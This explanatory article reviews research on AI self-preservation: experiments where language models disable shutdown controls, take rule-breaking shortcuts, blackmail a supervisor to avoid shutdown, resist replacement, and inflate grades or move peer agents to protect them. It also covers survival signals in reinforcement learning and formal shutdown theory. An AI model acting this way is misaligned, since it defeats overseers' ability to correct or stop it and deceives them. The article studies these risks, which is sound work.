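The results did not reassure every reader. One replied that a model which blocks shutdown to finish a maths quiz is already reasoning the way Omohundro and Bostrom feared, and that developers can't write a special instruction for every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers responded by distinguishing narrow instrumental reasoning, in which the model blocks shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task, from a general habit of self-protection that training might produce. The narrow kind is enough to explain the results. It could still become a serious problem in agents that work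 on long tasks, because shutdown would nearly always interrupt something.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) later looked for similar behaviour in more ordinary work. It gave ten models seven office-style tasks, such as keeping a service running on a tight budget or submitting an analysis before the computer running it goes out of service. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In most versions, the shortcut would help but broke the rules. Some shortcuts involved interfering with shutdown controls. Others involved taking another team's money or using somebody else's account, so only part of the experiment concerns self-preservation.

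The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it.

The experimenters also changed one feature of the tasks at a time. When the official procedure couldn't work, shortcuts rose from 4 of 210 runs to 37 of 210. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it in about 8% of runs if it helped and about 0.5% if it didn't. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference on average, and adding existential language made almost none. These results are good evidence that the models took shortcuts as a means to an end, but that end seems to have been finishing the task rather than staying in operation.

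Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also tried simple remedies on the two Gemini models, using the three tasks with the most shortcuts and no working official procedure. Without a remedy, the models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy and an approved way to report that the task was stuck each cut this to 4 of 18. The samples are small, but the second remedy makes sense for a hospital robot. If it can count "I couldn't deliver this, and here is why" as a finished job, it has less reason to force its way past an obstacle. Serious misconduct can also have motives other than survival. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face that July seemed driven mainly by interest in how their test's scorer worked.

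### Resistance that depends on the story

The best-known case of a model apparently protecting itself comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) placed models in fictional companies. In one scenario, as Thorstad recounts it, Claude could infer from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* (2026), the model resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios that threatened its goals or its existence. The researchers had told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

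That instruction makes the result hard to interpret. A model that thinks about its goals and then resists replacement may be showing instrumental self-preservation. But the scenario also resembles a thriller, with a secret, a deadline and a villain, and the model may be continuing the plot as a typical thriller would.

Anthropic came to favour the second explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to these tests, describes how the company changed its safety training. Researchers at first suspected that later stages of training had rewarded the behaviour by mistake. The Indian Express reports that they now trace it to the earlier stage, in which the model learns from internet text, including text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Later training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, which did little to discourage the behaviour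 in a model that could act by itself.

Explaining to Claude the reasons for good behaviour worked better than showing it examples, which helped only a little. In *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*, Thubron (2026) adds that the new material included fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, and that Anthropic's models have not blackmailed anybody in testing since Claude Haiku 4.5.

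If training a model on different stories changes how it behaves under threat, that supports the imitation account. It doesn't prove where the behaviour came from, because a treatment can work without reversing the original cause, as aspirin does for headaches. Retraining could also have taught Claude to weigh its goals differently, or to recognise this kind of test. Still, the imitation account explains why the model protected itself in such a theatrical way, which the instrumental account doesn't.

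Older tests asked models what they would prefer. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) cites a finding by Perez and colleagues (2023) that models with more training on human feedback expressed stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown. Davaripour's own experiment has a very small model choose between answers that accept a shutdown and answers that keep a process running. He warns that choosing to keep the process running doesn't demonstrate a motive, because a model may give whichever answer seems to fit the question.

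The more recent *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by checking whether a model is consistent. It used 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace one AI system with another. The new system always had better average test scores, by up to five percentage points. Each model judged every scenario twice with the same scores, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one. The researchers recorded self-preservation when a model contradicted itself by choosing to keep the old system while playing the old one, and to install the new system while playing the new one.

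Thirteen of the 23 models were inconsistent in this way more than 40% of the time. The rates ran from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4, with GPT-5.2 at 61.3%. Models often objected that switching would be risky or expensive when they played the old system, but dismissed the same concerns when they played the new one. The inconsistency was greatest when the two systems were almost equally good. More reasoning usually reduced it. The rate for one small model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 41.6% to 85.6% when the researchers turned its reasoning off.

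Migliarini and colleagues also had models judge the same scenarios as outsiders. Among the models with the highest rates, verdicts given as an outsider agreed much more with those given as the new system than with those given as the old one. The researchers conclude that the problem lies mainly in the old system resisting replacement. But a model that argued for whichever role it was assigned would produce the same pattern, because the new system was better and only arguing for the old one required distortion. The roles existed only in the prompt, and no model was going to lose anything. Imitation therefore seems the best explanation of these results.

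The effects of wording fit this reading fairly well. In one version of Qwen3-30B, the rate rose from 76.6% to 81.4% when the prompt mentioned a competitor, and fell to 67.9% when it described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one. A direct instruction to accept replacement lowered the rate to 32.1%. But an agent with real goals might also prefer a fine-tuned successor, which would be more likely to share those goals. The lower rate for fine-tuned successors therefore doesn't rule out instrumental self-preservation.

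A low score in this test isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement either. When the researchers used real model names and published test results, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including models with worse scores. That may be safer than resisting, but a hospital wouldn't want a robot that agrees to be replaced by a worse one.

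Some models protect other AI systems. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In some scenarios, the model had to grade another AI agent whose work was so poor that an honest grade would lead to its shutdown. In others, it had to manage files on a server that stored the other agent and was about to close. Models inflated grades, disabled shutdown settings or moved the other agent to safety, although the prompt didn't tell them to protect it. Rates of this behavior reached 99% when the other agent had been cooperative in the past, and some models protected even uncooperative agents. Dawn Song, who led the research, explained in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the models learned about the relationship from documents they found during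 the task.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) reports a replication with five of these models. The main effect held up, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. Another version of the test replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, protection for the human did not differ significantly from protection for the AI. Kimi K3, one of the newest models in the replication, usually wrote in its reasoning that it was going against its instructions and why.

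Instrumental self-preservation can't easily explain this, because protecting the other agent interfered with the assigned task and did nothing obvious to keep the model itself running. A survival drive doesn't explain it either. Potter and her colleagues suggested to Fortune (2026) that models may have picked up the human habit of protecting others, or may be generally averse to harming other agents. The human comparison fits both ideas and is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. Potter and her colleagues also found stronger self-preservation when another agent was present, which is easier to explain if models respond to the social situation than if they weigh the value of their own survival.

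This result is awkward for designers who hope to make an agent cautious on behalf of others. A robot that places no value on its own survival might still stop a nurse from switching off the robot beside it.

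## Building fear and survival signals into learning agents

Researchers have built several parts of animal caution into learning agents. Some agents have a form of fear that reduces their reward when danger is close. Others have something like hunger, or receive reward just for staying in operation. In each design, someone had to decide what would count as a loss, so these designs are a good test of whether copying an animal's caution also copies its stake in what happens to it.

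### Remembering what comes before a catastrophe

An agent that learns by trial and error can forget dangers it had learned to avoid. The deep Q-network (DQN), a well-known example, trains a neural network on a store of past experiences to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. As the agent gets better at staying away from a cliff, falls make up a shrinking share of that store. Its estimates near the edge drift, and eventually it walks off again.

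Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, tried to break this cycle with a method they had first published in 2016. They added a second network, the fear model, which keeps its own examples of danger. The method has four steps:

1. The designers decide which states count as catastrophes.
2. When the agent reaches a catastrophe, it puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that run into a safe buffer. The number of states that go into the danger buffer is the fear radius.
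3. After every move, the fear model trains on a sample that comes half from each buffer. It learns to give each state *s* a score *F*(*s*) between 0 and 1, where 1 means that a catastrophe is about to happen.
4. The agent multiplies this score by a fear factor, λ, and subtracts the result from the value it is learning to predict.

The DQN therefore learns towards the target

*y* = *r* + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − λ*F*(*s*′)

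where *r* is the reward for the latest move, *s*′ is the state it led to, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action available there. *F* is the danger signal. The stake is λ, together with the designers' list of catastrophes.

In one test problem, a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn moves the player about 0.01 to the left or right, with some random noise. The reward equals the position, so the player does best near the top, but going past either end is fatal. An ordinary DQN soon learned to play well, but with more training it settled on always moving right and fell. Lipton and his co-authors gave their version a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40. With these settings, a fear score of only 0.1 subtracts 4 from the reward, which is more than the player can earn in four turns. All the agents with this fear stopped falling within 14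 runs.

The fear has to start early enough to be useful. In a second problem, the agent pushes a cart from side to side to keep a pole balanced on it. With a short fear radius, some agents kept the pole up for millions of moves while others kept dropping it. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. The fear model did better with a radius of 20, and in the more successful runs it often gave middling scores of 0.1 to 0.5, which gave the agent an early sign of trouble.

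The results in three Atari games were more mixed. In Asteroids, the fearful agent scored higher and died less often than the ordinary DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary DQN scored nothing in a few thousand attempts, while the fearful one improved quickly. But in Seaquest, the fearful agent scored more points and died about as often as the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that it may have been accepting deaths in exchange for points, which a finite penalty allows when the reward is large enough.

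Lipton and colleagues also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best plan spends at most a fraction ε of its time in dangerous states, a perfectly accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. This is reassuring for a game in which good players avoid danger, but less so for a hospital robot that has to work beside fragile patients for 40% of its day, because the limit rises to 0.2.

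In these games, the catastrophe was always the loss of the agent's own life, but the method doesn't require that. The paper's opening examples are a car that hits pedestrians and a household robot that injures a child, and the designers could label either as a catastrophe without changing the algorithm. The fear model only learns what tends to come before the labeled events, so a careless label can reintroduce self-preservation. If a hospital's programmers mark every unexpected stop as a catastrophe, the fear model will learn that a nurse reaching for the off switch is a sign of danger.

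### Learning to fear death from examples

Intrinsic fear needs at least one catastrophe to learn from, which is a problem if the robot is expensive or the catastrophe is a patient's death. Young animals can learn some of their fears from their parents instead. Sanchez and colleagues copied this in a simulated street, which the agent sees through its own camera. The agent has to reach a goal by walking along the pavement. A run lasts at most 150 steps and ends early if the agent steps into the road, but no penalty marks this as a mistake.

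The researchers recorded 38 short sequences of the agent moving towards the road and 38 of it moving in other directions. A network with a memory learned to tell the two kinds apart. During training, the network compared the agent's last three views with the stored sequences and took away reward when they looked too much like the dangerous ones. A threshold set how close the match had to be, so a lower threshold made the agent more cautious. The researchers also tested an older version that compared single images instead of sequences.

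| Agent | Average length of a run | Average reward for the task |
|---|---|---|
| No fear signal | 115.1 steps | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 60.8 steps | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, low threshold (0.25) | 128.7 steps | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, middle threshold (0.60) | 135.4 steps | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, high threshold (0.95) | 108.0 steps | 0.001 |

The two more nervous agents lasted 12 to 18% longer than the agent with no fear, without having to die first. But hardly any of the agents reached the goal, whereas a method that started from a known good plan had scored 0.769 on the same task. The researchers attribute this to the learning algorithm exploring too little, which is plausible, since it never reached the goal without fear either. Run length is still a poor measure of useful caution, because an agent that stood on the pavement for all 150 steps would have outlasted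 every agent in the table.

The paper describes its subject as avoiding death, but its fear signal assigns no value to staying alive. The signal reduces the agent's reward when a scene looks like the 38 dangerous examples. If somebody ended the run while the agent was facing a wall, the signal would add no penalty. Trained on 38 recordings of a robot edging towards a patient's drip stand, the same network should learn to keep robots away from drip stands.

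The agent that feared single images had the opposite of a survival drive. Its fear signal subtracted points at every step, about half a point on average, whatever the agent was looking at. Each extra step lowered its total, so its best plan was to walk into the road and end the run.

### Rewards for staying upright

Small constant rewards have large effects when a run can end. Suppose an agent receives a reward *c* at every step, on top of whatever else it earns. Over a run of *T* steps, with a discount of γ, this adds

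*c*(1 − γ^*T*) / (1 − γ)

A programmer might add a constant *c* to the reward at every step to keep the numbers tidy. If runs can end, this also gives the agent an incentive to prolong the run when *c* is positive, or to end it sooner when *c* is negative. If runs never end, the constant makes no difference, because every plan receives the same amount.

Designers of simulated walking robots deliberately add a constant positive reward for staying upright. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page describes a two-legged robot in Gymnasium, a popular collection of training environments. The robot starts by moving its joints more or less at random and falls almost at once, so a reward for staying up gives it something to learn from before it can walk. TorchWM's *MuJoCo* guide shows a set-up that gives a reward of 5 for every step in which the robot is "healthy" and ends the run when it isn't. With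 a discount factor of 0.99, the future rewards for staying healthy forever total 5 / (1 − 0.99) = 500, and the robot loses all of them if it falls.

Most of the robot's reward is for not falling over. The same set-up also rewards it at each step with 1.25 times its forward speed, so walking at one metre a second earns an extra 1.25 a step, or 125 over an endless run. Ignoring the small penalties for effort, a robot that stands still for ever gets 500 and one that walks for ever at that speed gets 625.

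The designers also decide what "healthy" means. In the TorchWM example, it means that the torso is between 1 and 2 metres above the ground. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* tells users to choose limits that suit the height of their robot, and its example for a four-legged one runs from 0.48 to 0.68 metres. With those limits, a robot in perfect working order would count as dead during training if it crouched to 0.47 metres.

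Designers can also make a robot afraid of falling by replacing the survival bonus with a penalty of 500 for a fall. If the robot falls after *T* steps, the bonus would have given it 500 − 500γ^*T*, and the penalty gives it −500γ^*T*. The difference is 500 whenever the fall happens, so the two rewards favour the same plans for avoiding falls. They differ when a person stops a robot that is still standing. The robot with the bonus loses the rest of its 500, while the robot with the penalty loses only the reward for the walking it would have done. The bonus probably makes learning easier because it gives the robot feedback at every step instead of only at the end. That is a reason to use it during training, but it doesn't show that careful walking requires a stake in survival.

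### Keeping the body in balance

Homeostatic reinforcement learning starts from hunger instead of fear. Animals keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near a set level, and feel an urge to act when one drifts away. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin turned this into a reward in 2011. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, write it as

*r*ₜ₊₁ = β(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁)

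*D* is the drive, which measures how far the agent's internal state is from its set level, and β is a positive constant. The agent earns reward by getting closer to the set level and loses reward by moving away.

One of their experiments uses an energy level with a set level of 0, defines *D* as the square of the energy level and sets β to 100. A meal adds 0.1, so an agent at −0.5 moves to −0.4, *D* falls from 0.25 to 0.16 and the reward is 9. At −0.1, the same meal gives a reward of only 1. At 0, the reward is −1, because the meal takes the agent above its set level.

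This produces some caution even without a fear model. Suppose the agent at −0.5 can choose between a certain gain of 0.2 and an even chance of 0.4 or nothing. The certain gain earns 16, while the gamble earns 24 or 0, which averages 12. The agent therefore takes the safe option, even though both offer the same amount of food on average. It can also prepare for threats. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a simulated animal that hears a bell before each spell of cold and learns to start shivering at the bell, before its temperature has dropped.

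In the original theory, an agent's body stayed the same if the agent did nothing, so it could reach its set level once and then rest indefinitely. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) made the internal state drift by itself, as it does in animals, and allowed the agent to die if a variable went too far out of range. Yoshida and Man's agents use 0.003 of energy per step, and the run ends if energy falls below −1, so an agent that started at 0 and never ate would last about 333 steps.

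Such agents avoid breakdown because of a simple piece of algebra. Leaving out β, the discounted sum of their rewards over an endless run is

*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The agent can't change *D*₀, its starting point, so it can only get more reward by keeping all the later values of *D* small, which means staying near the set level. Starvation is at the far end of the scale, and every step toward it reduces the agent's reward.

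This isn't quite a drive to survive, though. Suppose shutdown ends the rewards, as a terminal state normally does. An agent at its set level has a *D*₀ of zero, so the sum above can't be more than zero, and the agent loses no reward by being switched off. A hungry agent at −0.5 with food nearby loses the reward it would have earned by recovering, which is up to 25. A hungry agent with no food in reach is better off being switched off, since starving the rest of the way to −1 would bring a total reward of −75 before discounting. The same agent can therefore have a reason to continue, a reason to stop or neither, depending on its battery and whether food is in reach. If the designers instead gave a switched-off agent an energy of −1, shutdown would always be a loss.

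Yoshida and colleagues point out that in ordinary reinforcement learning the designer decides what earns reward, and they offer homeostasis as a better account of where an animal's rewards come from. This is persuasive for animals, but a robot's designer still has to choose the variables and their target levels. A homeostatic agent protects itself because its designers chose variables that measure its own body. The formula would work just as well with variables outside the robot, such as the temperature of a ward or a patient's blood sugar. When Yoshida and Man added a second agent's drive to the first agent's, the first agent began to share its food.

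### Keeping options open

In the approaches so far, designers can replace the agent's stake with another, but the maximum occupancy principle gives them much less freedom to do so. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents have no goal except to do as many different things as possible. Food and safety matter only because a dead agent can't do anything. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes this as reversing the usual view, so that rewards become a means of staying alive.

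The principle measures variety by entropy, which is high when an agent's next move is hard to predict. In the simplest version, each step earns

−Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the probability of each action and the sum covers all the actions available. An agent that chooses at random among nine moves earns ln 9, or about 2.2. A dead agent has one option, which is to stay dead, and ln 1 is zero. With a discount of 0.99, the living agent can look forward to at most about 220 and the dead one to nothing. Nobody wrote a survival bonus into this agent, but it has one anyway.

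In one simulation, an agent loses a unit of energy at every step and can find food in the corners of four rooms. It roams through all the rooms when it has plenty of energy and goes straight to the food when it is running out. In another, a mouse lures a cat around an obstacle and then takes the food the cat was guarding. The mouse goes clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, while a comparison mouse that receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive goes clockwise up to 90% of the time. When the task is to balance a pole, the agent with the survival reward holds the pole almost still, because that is safest, while the agent designed to seek variety swings it from side to side.

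The entropy-seeking agent therefore treats survival only as a means and takes risks that a pure survivor wouldn't. Most instrumental self-preservation ends when the task is finished or another robot can take over. But this agent's task is to keep acting, which it can never finish, and another robot's freedom doesn't add to its own. In practice, it would be about as hard to satisfy as an agent with a survival drive.

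The agent's apparent survival instinct came from counting how many options it had, and a small change to the formula removes it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider an agent whose reward is its entropy minus the logarithm of the number of actions available. The living agent with nine moves now gets ln 9 − ln 9 = 0, and the dead agent gets ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. Death is therefore no worse than life, and the agent's best plan is to wander at random, even if that takes it off a cliff.

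Designers still choose which states count as death, such as a four-legged robot's body touching the ground. They can also make the agent seek variety in what happens in the world as well as in its own actions. In one simulation, an agent controls a fence that, when closed, keeps its pet in one part of an arena. When only variety in its own actions counted, the agent left the fence open about half the time. When variety in the world counted equally, it left the fence open nearly all the time, which let the pet wander.

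A raven leaps in front of a carcass to find out whether the animal is dead. An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle has something to lose, but that doesn't make it careful in the same way. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) works through a small example in which the agent's only real choice is between finding out which of two worlds it is in and producing random noise. The agent chooses to find out only a third of the time, because the principle rewards variety, which noise provides and a predictable answer doesn't.

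### Costs that designers fix in advance

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an agent whose basic motives are built into one component, the intrinsic cost. This component measures the agent's current discomfort, and learning can't alter it. A second component, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort. The agent uses its world model to predict the outcomes of different actions and picks the actions with the lowest predicted cost. LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could measure a robot's energy supply, for example, or signs of happiness in the people around it.

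The architecture can therefore give an agent a stake in its own condition or in that of others, and LeCun can consistently hold that machines have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in. But the agent's own condition is much easier to measure than anybody else's. A battery's charge is already available as a number. To measure a patient's pain, the fixed component would have to recognise pain in faces and voices before the agent had learned anything about patients. This is probably one reason why so many experiments use the agent's own energy, height or remaining lives. In a simulation with one agent, there may also be nobody else to protect.

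Training an agent to avoid damage to itself sometimes produces nearly the right behavior. In *Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2024), Xiangkun He and colleagues trained a driving agent with a model of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. They report that it drove about as well as 30 qualified human drivers in dangerous situations. A crash that wrecks a car usually hurts the people inside, so a car that avoided damage to itself would protect its passengers most of the time.

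A self-driving car trained only to avoid damage to itself would protect other people less well. Hitting a pedestrian may only dent the bonnet, while swerving into a concrete post could destroy the car. An empty car should hit the post, but this one would hit the pedestrian. Designers can avoid this by training the car to minimise injuries instead of damage to itself. The parts that detect danger and apply the brakes could stay the same.

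### Whether a capable learner needs a survival drive

Designers might still have to accept agents that care what happens to themselves if agents couldn't become capable otherwise. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like a brain, doubts that a capable learner needs most of our innate drives. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides possible innate drives into those that general intelligence requires, such as curiosity; those that humans happen to have, such as altruism; and those that no human has but a programmer could write, such as a basic desire for a larger bank balance. A survival drive seems to belong with altruism, as something evolution gave us that a programmer could leave out.

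Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, disagree, arguing that an agent that must keep itself going has to learn how its actions affect its future, and that this knowledge will help it in unfamiliar situations. They cite the maximum occupancy principle and homeostatic learning as support, and they accept that an agent with a motive to persist might resist shutdown. They also note that "death" in most simulations is only a reset. A real robot could face a permanent loss.

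The experiments so far don't settle this, because none of them compared an agent that has a stake in its own fate with one that has an equally strong stake in someone else's, and then tested both in a new environment. Language models are some evidence for Byrnes's view, since they learn a great deal from predicting text without any reward for continuing to run. But that text was written by people who had bodies to look after, and a robot in a collapsed building may need skills that text doesn't teach.

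Of the designs above, only the maximum occupancy principle requires the agent to value its own future, because it mainly rewards the agent's freedom to act. Homeostatic learning requires this as a theory of animals, but not as a way to train robots. Intrinsic fear, fear from examples and the intrinsic cost can all protect whatever their designers choose, and a penalty for falling can replace a survival bonus. Copying an animal's caution therefore doesn't automatically copy its concern for its own survival, though designers can easily introduce that concern by accident if they reward time in operation or treat every stop as a disaster. An agent with no fear or hunger signals may still have other reasons to keep running, such as a task to finish.

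## Why an agent that values its own survival resists shutdown and correction

Suppose a hospital robot has a survival drive, whether by design or by accident. The drive gives it a reason to resist being switched off, but it may value other things more than its survival. If it also cares about patients, it might let a nurse stop it when it is about to hurt a patient. Whether it does depends on how strong the drive is compared with the harm, and a simple game shows when the robot would resist.

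### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a robot that wants what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot has an action in mind that is worth *U* to the person, and *U* may be positive or negative. It has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which gives *U*.
- It can announce its plan and wait. The person then lets it go ahead, which gives *U*, or switches it off, which gives 0.
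- It can switch itself off, which also gives 0.

In one example, the robot is about to move a patient's bed. Moving it is worth +10 if the wheels are clear, which has probability 0.7, and −20 if a drip line is caught in them, which has probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the nurse can see the drip line and presses the switch only when it is caught, waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot therefore does better by 6 if it leaves the switch alone, even though nobody has taught it to obey.

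Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors prove that this holds in general. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative. The benefit comes from the robot's uncertainty, so a robot that was certain of *U* would gain nothing by waiting. It would bypass the switch if there were any chance that the person would stop a useful action by mistake.

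### Adding a survival drive

The robot in this game places no value on its own continuation. The following extension, which gives it a survival drive, is this reference's own calculation. Let *k* be the value that the robot places on still running afterwards, measured in the same units as *U*. Write E for an average weighted by probability, P for a probability, and max(*U*, 0) for whichever of *U* and 0 is larger. The two main options now pay:

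- bypassing the switch: E[*U*] + *k*
- waiting for the person: E[max(*U*, 0)] + *k* × P(*U* ≥ 0)

Waiting avoids the harm in the cases where *U* is negative, but in those same cases the robot loses *k*. It therefore bypasses the switch when

*k* > E[−*U* | *U* < 0]

The right-hand side is the average harm in the cases where the robot does harm. In the example, bypassing the switch is worth 1 + *k* and waiting is worth 7 + 0.7*k*, so the robot bypasses the switch when *k* is above 20. If the caught drip line were a minor nuisance worth −2, bypassing would be worth 6.4 + *k*, waiting would still be worth 7 + 0.7*k*, and the threshold would fall to 2.

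This threshold stays at 20 whether the chance of catching the drip line and hurting the patient is 3% or 90%, because the benefit of waiting and the loss of *k* both arise only when the nurse presses the switch. A robot that is almost certain to hurt the patient will therefore still bypass the switch if *k* is 21.

People first lose the ability to correct small harms. A robot whose *k* is 5 lets the nurse stop it from doing 20 units of harm but not from doing 2. If a hospital tested the off switch only in emergencies, the switch would always work, and staff would not discover the problem until somebody tried to stop the robot from doing something minor, such as parking in a doorway. Most corrections are minor, and they are how people find out that something is wrong before it becomes serious.

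A robot can also become harder to correct as it learns more, even if its survival drive stays the same. Suppose the possible harms are 2 and 38, equally likely, and the robot can't tell in advance which it is risking. The average is 20, so a robot whose *k* is 10 waits every time. Once it learns to tell the two apart, it waits only when the harm would be 38.

The survival bonus for walking robots, worth 500 over an endless run, suggests how large *k* might be. The simulated robots had no information about off switches. But if a robot with the same bonus understood that a nurse could end its run, its *k* would be 500, and it would let the nurse do so only to prevent harms it rated above 500.

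Designers can offset a survival drive to some extent by making the robot less certain about *U*. If *U* is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, the average harm in the bad cases is 5, so the robot bypasses the switch when *k* is above 5. If the range is −40 to 60, the threshold rises to 20. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Designers could instead rank a person's instruction to stop above everything else, so that no value of *k* can outweigh it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for utilities of this general kind, in which no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another.

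### Thornley's theorem

The off-switch game assumes that the robot wants what is good for people. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) drops that assumption and considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. These choices change only the probability that somebody presses the button, not what happens in either case.

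His first theorem states that an agent that prefers the button to remain unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and that an agent that prefers the opposite will reliably try to cause it. The theorem has six assumptions:

1. The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead, and predicts what it would do after each choice.
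3. It doesn't care whether it has tried to interfere with the button, only about what follows.
4. It doesn't care if probability moves between outcomes that it ranks equally.
5. If it ranks *X* at least as high as *Y*, and *Y* at least as high as *Z*, it ranks *X* at least as high as *Z*.
6. It prefers *X* to *Y* exactly when it prefers a higher chance of *X* and a lower chance of *Y*.

To see how the proof works, suppose that people will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone and 0.1 if the agent interferes. Interfering raises the agent's chance of continuing to run from 0.5 to 0.9. By the sixth assumption, an agent that prefers to keep running must prefer the higher chance. The third assumption rules out any aversion to interfering that might stop the agent.

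A survival drive gives an agent the preference that the theorem requires, at least when continuing to run does no harm that the agent cares about. Even a weak drive is enough, because interfering with shutdown requires no sacrifice in this setting. Thornley shows that patient agents will sometimes interfere even when it does require a sacrifice. In his example, an agent whose goal is to discover facts gives up discovering 50 facts now to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering 101 later.

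Agents without a survival drive can also have reasons to resist shutdown. Suppose the fact-finding agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Thornley proves that if the agent can compare every pair and its preferences are consistent, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it usually has a reason to interfere with the shutdown button. Training methods that remove preferences about running time are meant to avoid this by dropping the assumption that the agent can compare every pair.

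Thornley's theorem is consistent with the off-switch game, where the robot leaves its switch alone, because interfering in that game changes more than the probability of a press. A robot that waits for a well-informed nurse keeps running only when its plan is good, whereas one that disables the switch keeps running even when the plan is bad. The game therefore falls outside the theorem's setting, and which result applies to a real shutdown depends on which setting is more like it.

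### What a request to stop changes

Thorstad thinks Thornley's setting leaves out something important, which is that instructions can change an agent's preferences. Thorstad's dog generally prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but once he tells it to stop, it prefers to drop the thing. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that hasn't been told anything, so Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down.

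A request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful, particularly if the person can express how worried they are, so the agent may come to believe that it would do better to stop. Once someone has asked the agent to stop, disabling the shutdown button is also disobedient, and an agent that cares about people's wishes needn't be indifferent to that. If it isn't indifferent, Thornley's third assumption fails.

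Both effects can still work on an agent with a survival drive, but they have to outweigh it. Suppose that the nurse's request convinces the robot that moving the bed would do 20 units of harm, and that the robot values honouring the request at *R*. Refusing pays *k* − 20 and complying pays *R*, so it refuses when

*k* > 20 + *R*

If *R* is 10, a robot whose *k* is 25 complies, although it would have refused if it had cared only about the harm. The request raises the threshold for refusal, but a robot with a high enough *k* still refuses. For a robot that cares only about its survival, the harm and *R* are both zero, so the request is useful only as a warning that somebody is about to press the button.

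Thorstad is mainly concerned with catastrophes that threaten humanity. His reply works well for those cases, because a harm that large would outweigh most survival drives. He accepts that the reply depends on the agent caring somewhat about what people want.

His reply is weaker for everyday corrections. Suppose an engineer asks the robot to stop for an update that will make it take corners more slowly. The robot has hurt nobody, so the request is evidence of very little harm, and the outcome depends almost entirely on *R*. Removing the survival drive may be harder still. Engineers who want to remove the drive before it causes trouble cannot cite an injury, and the robot can predict that it will be easier to switch off afterwards.

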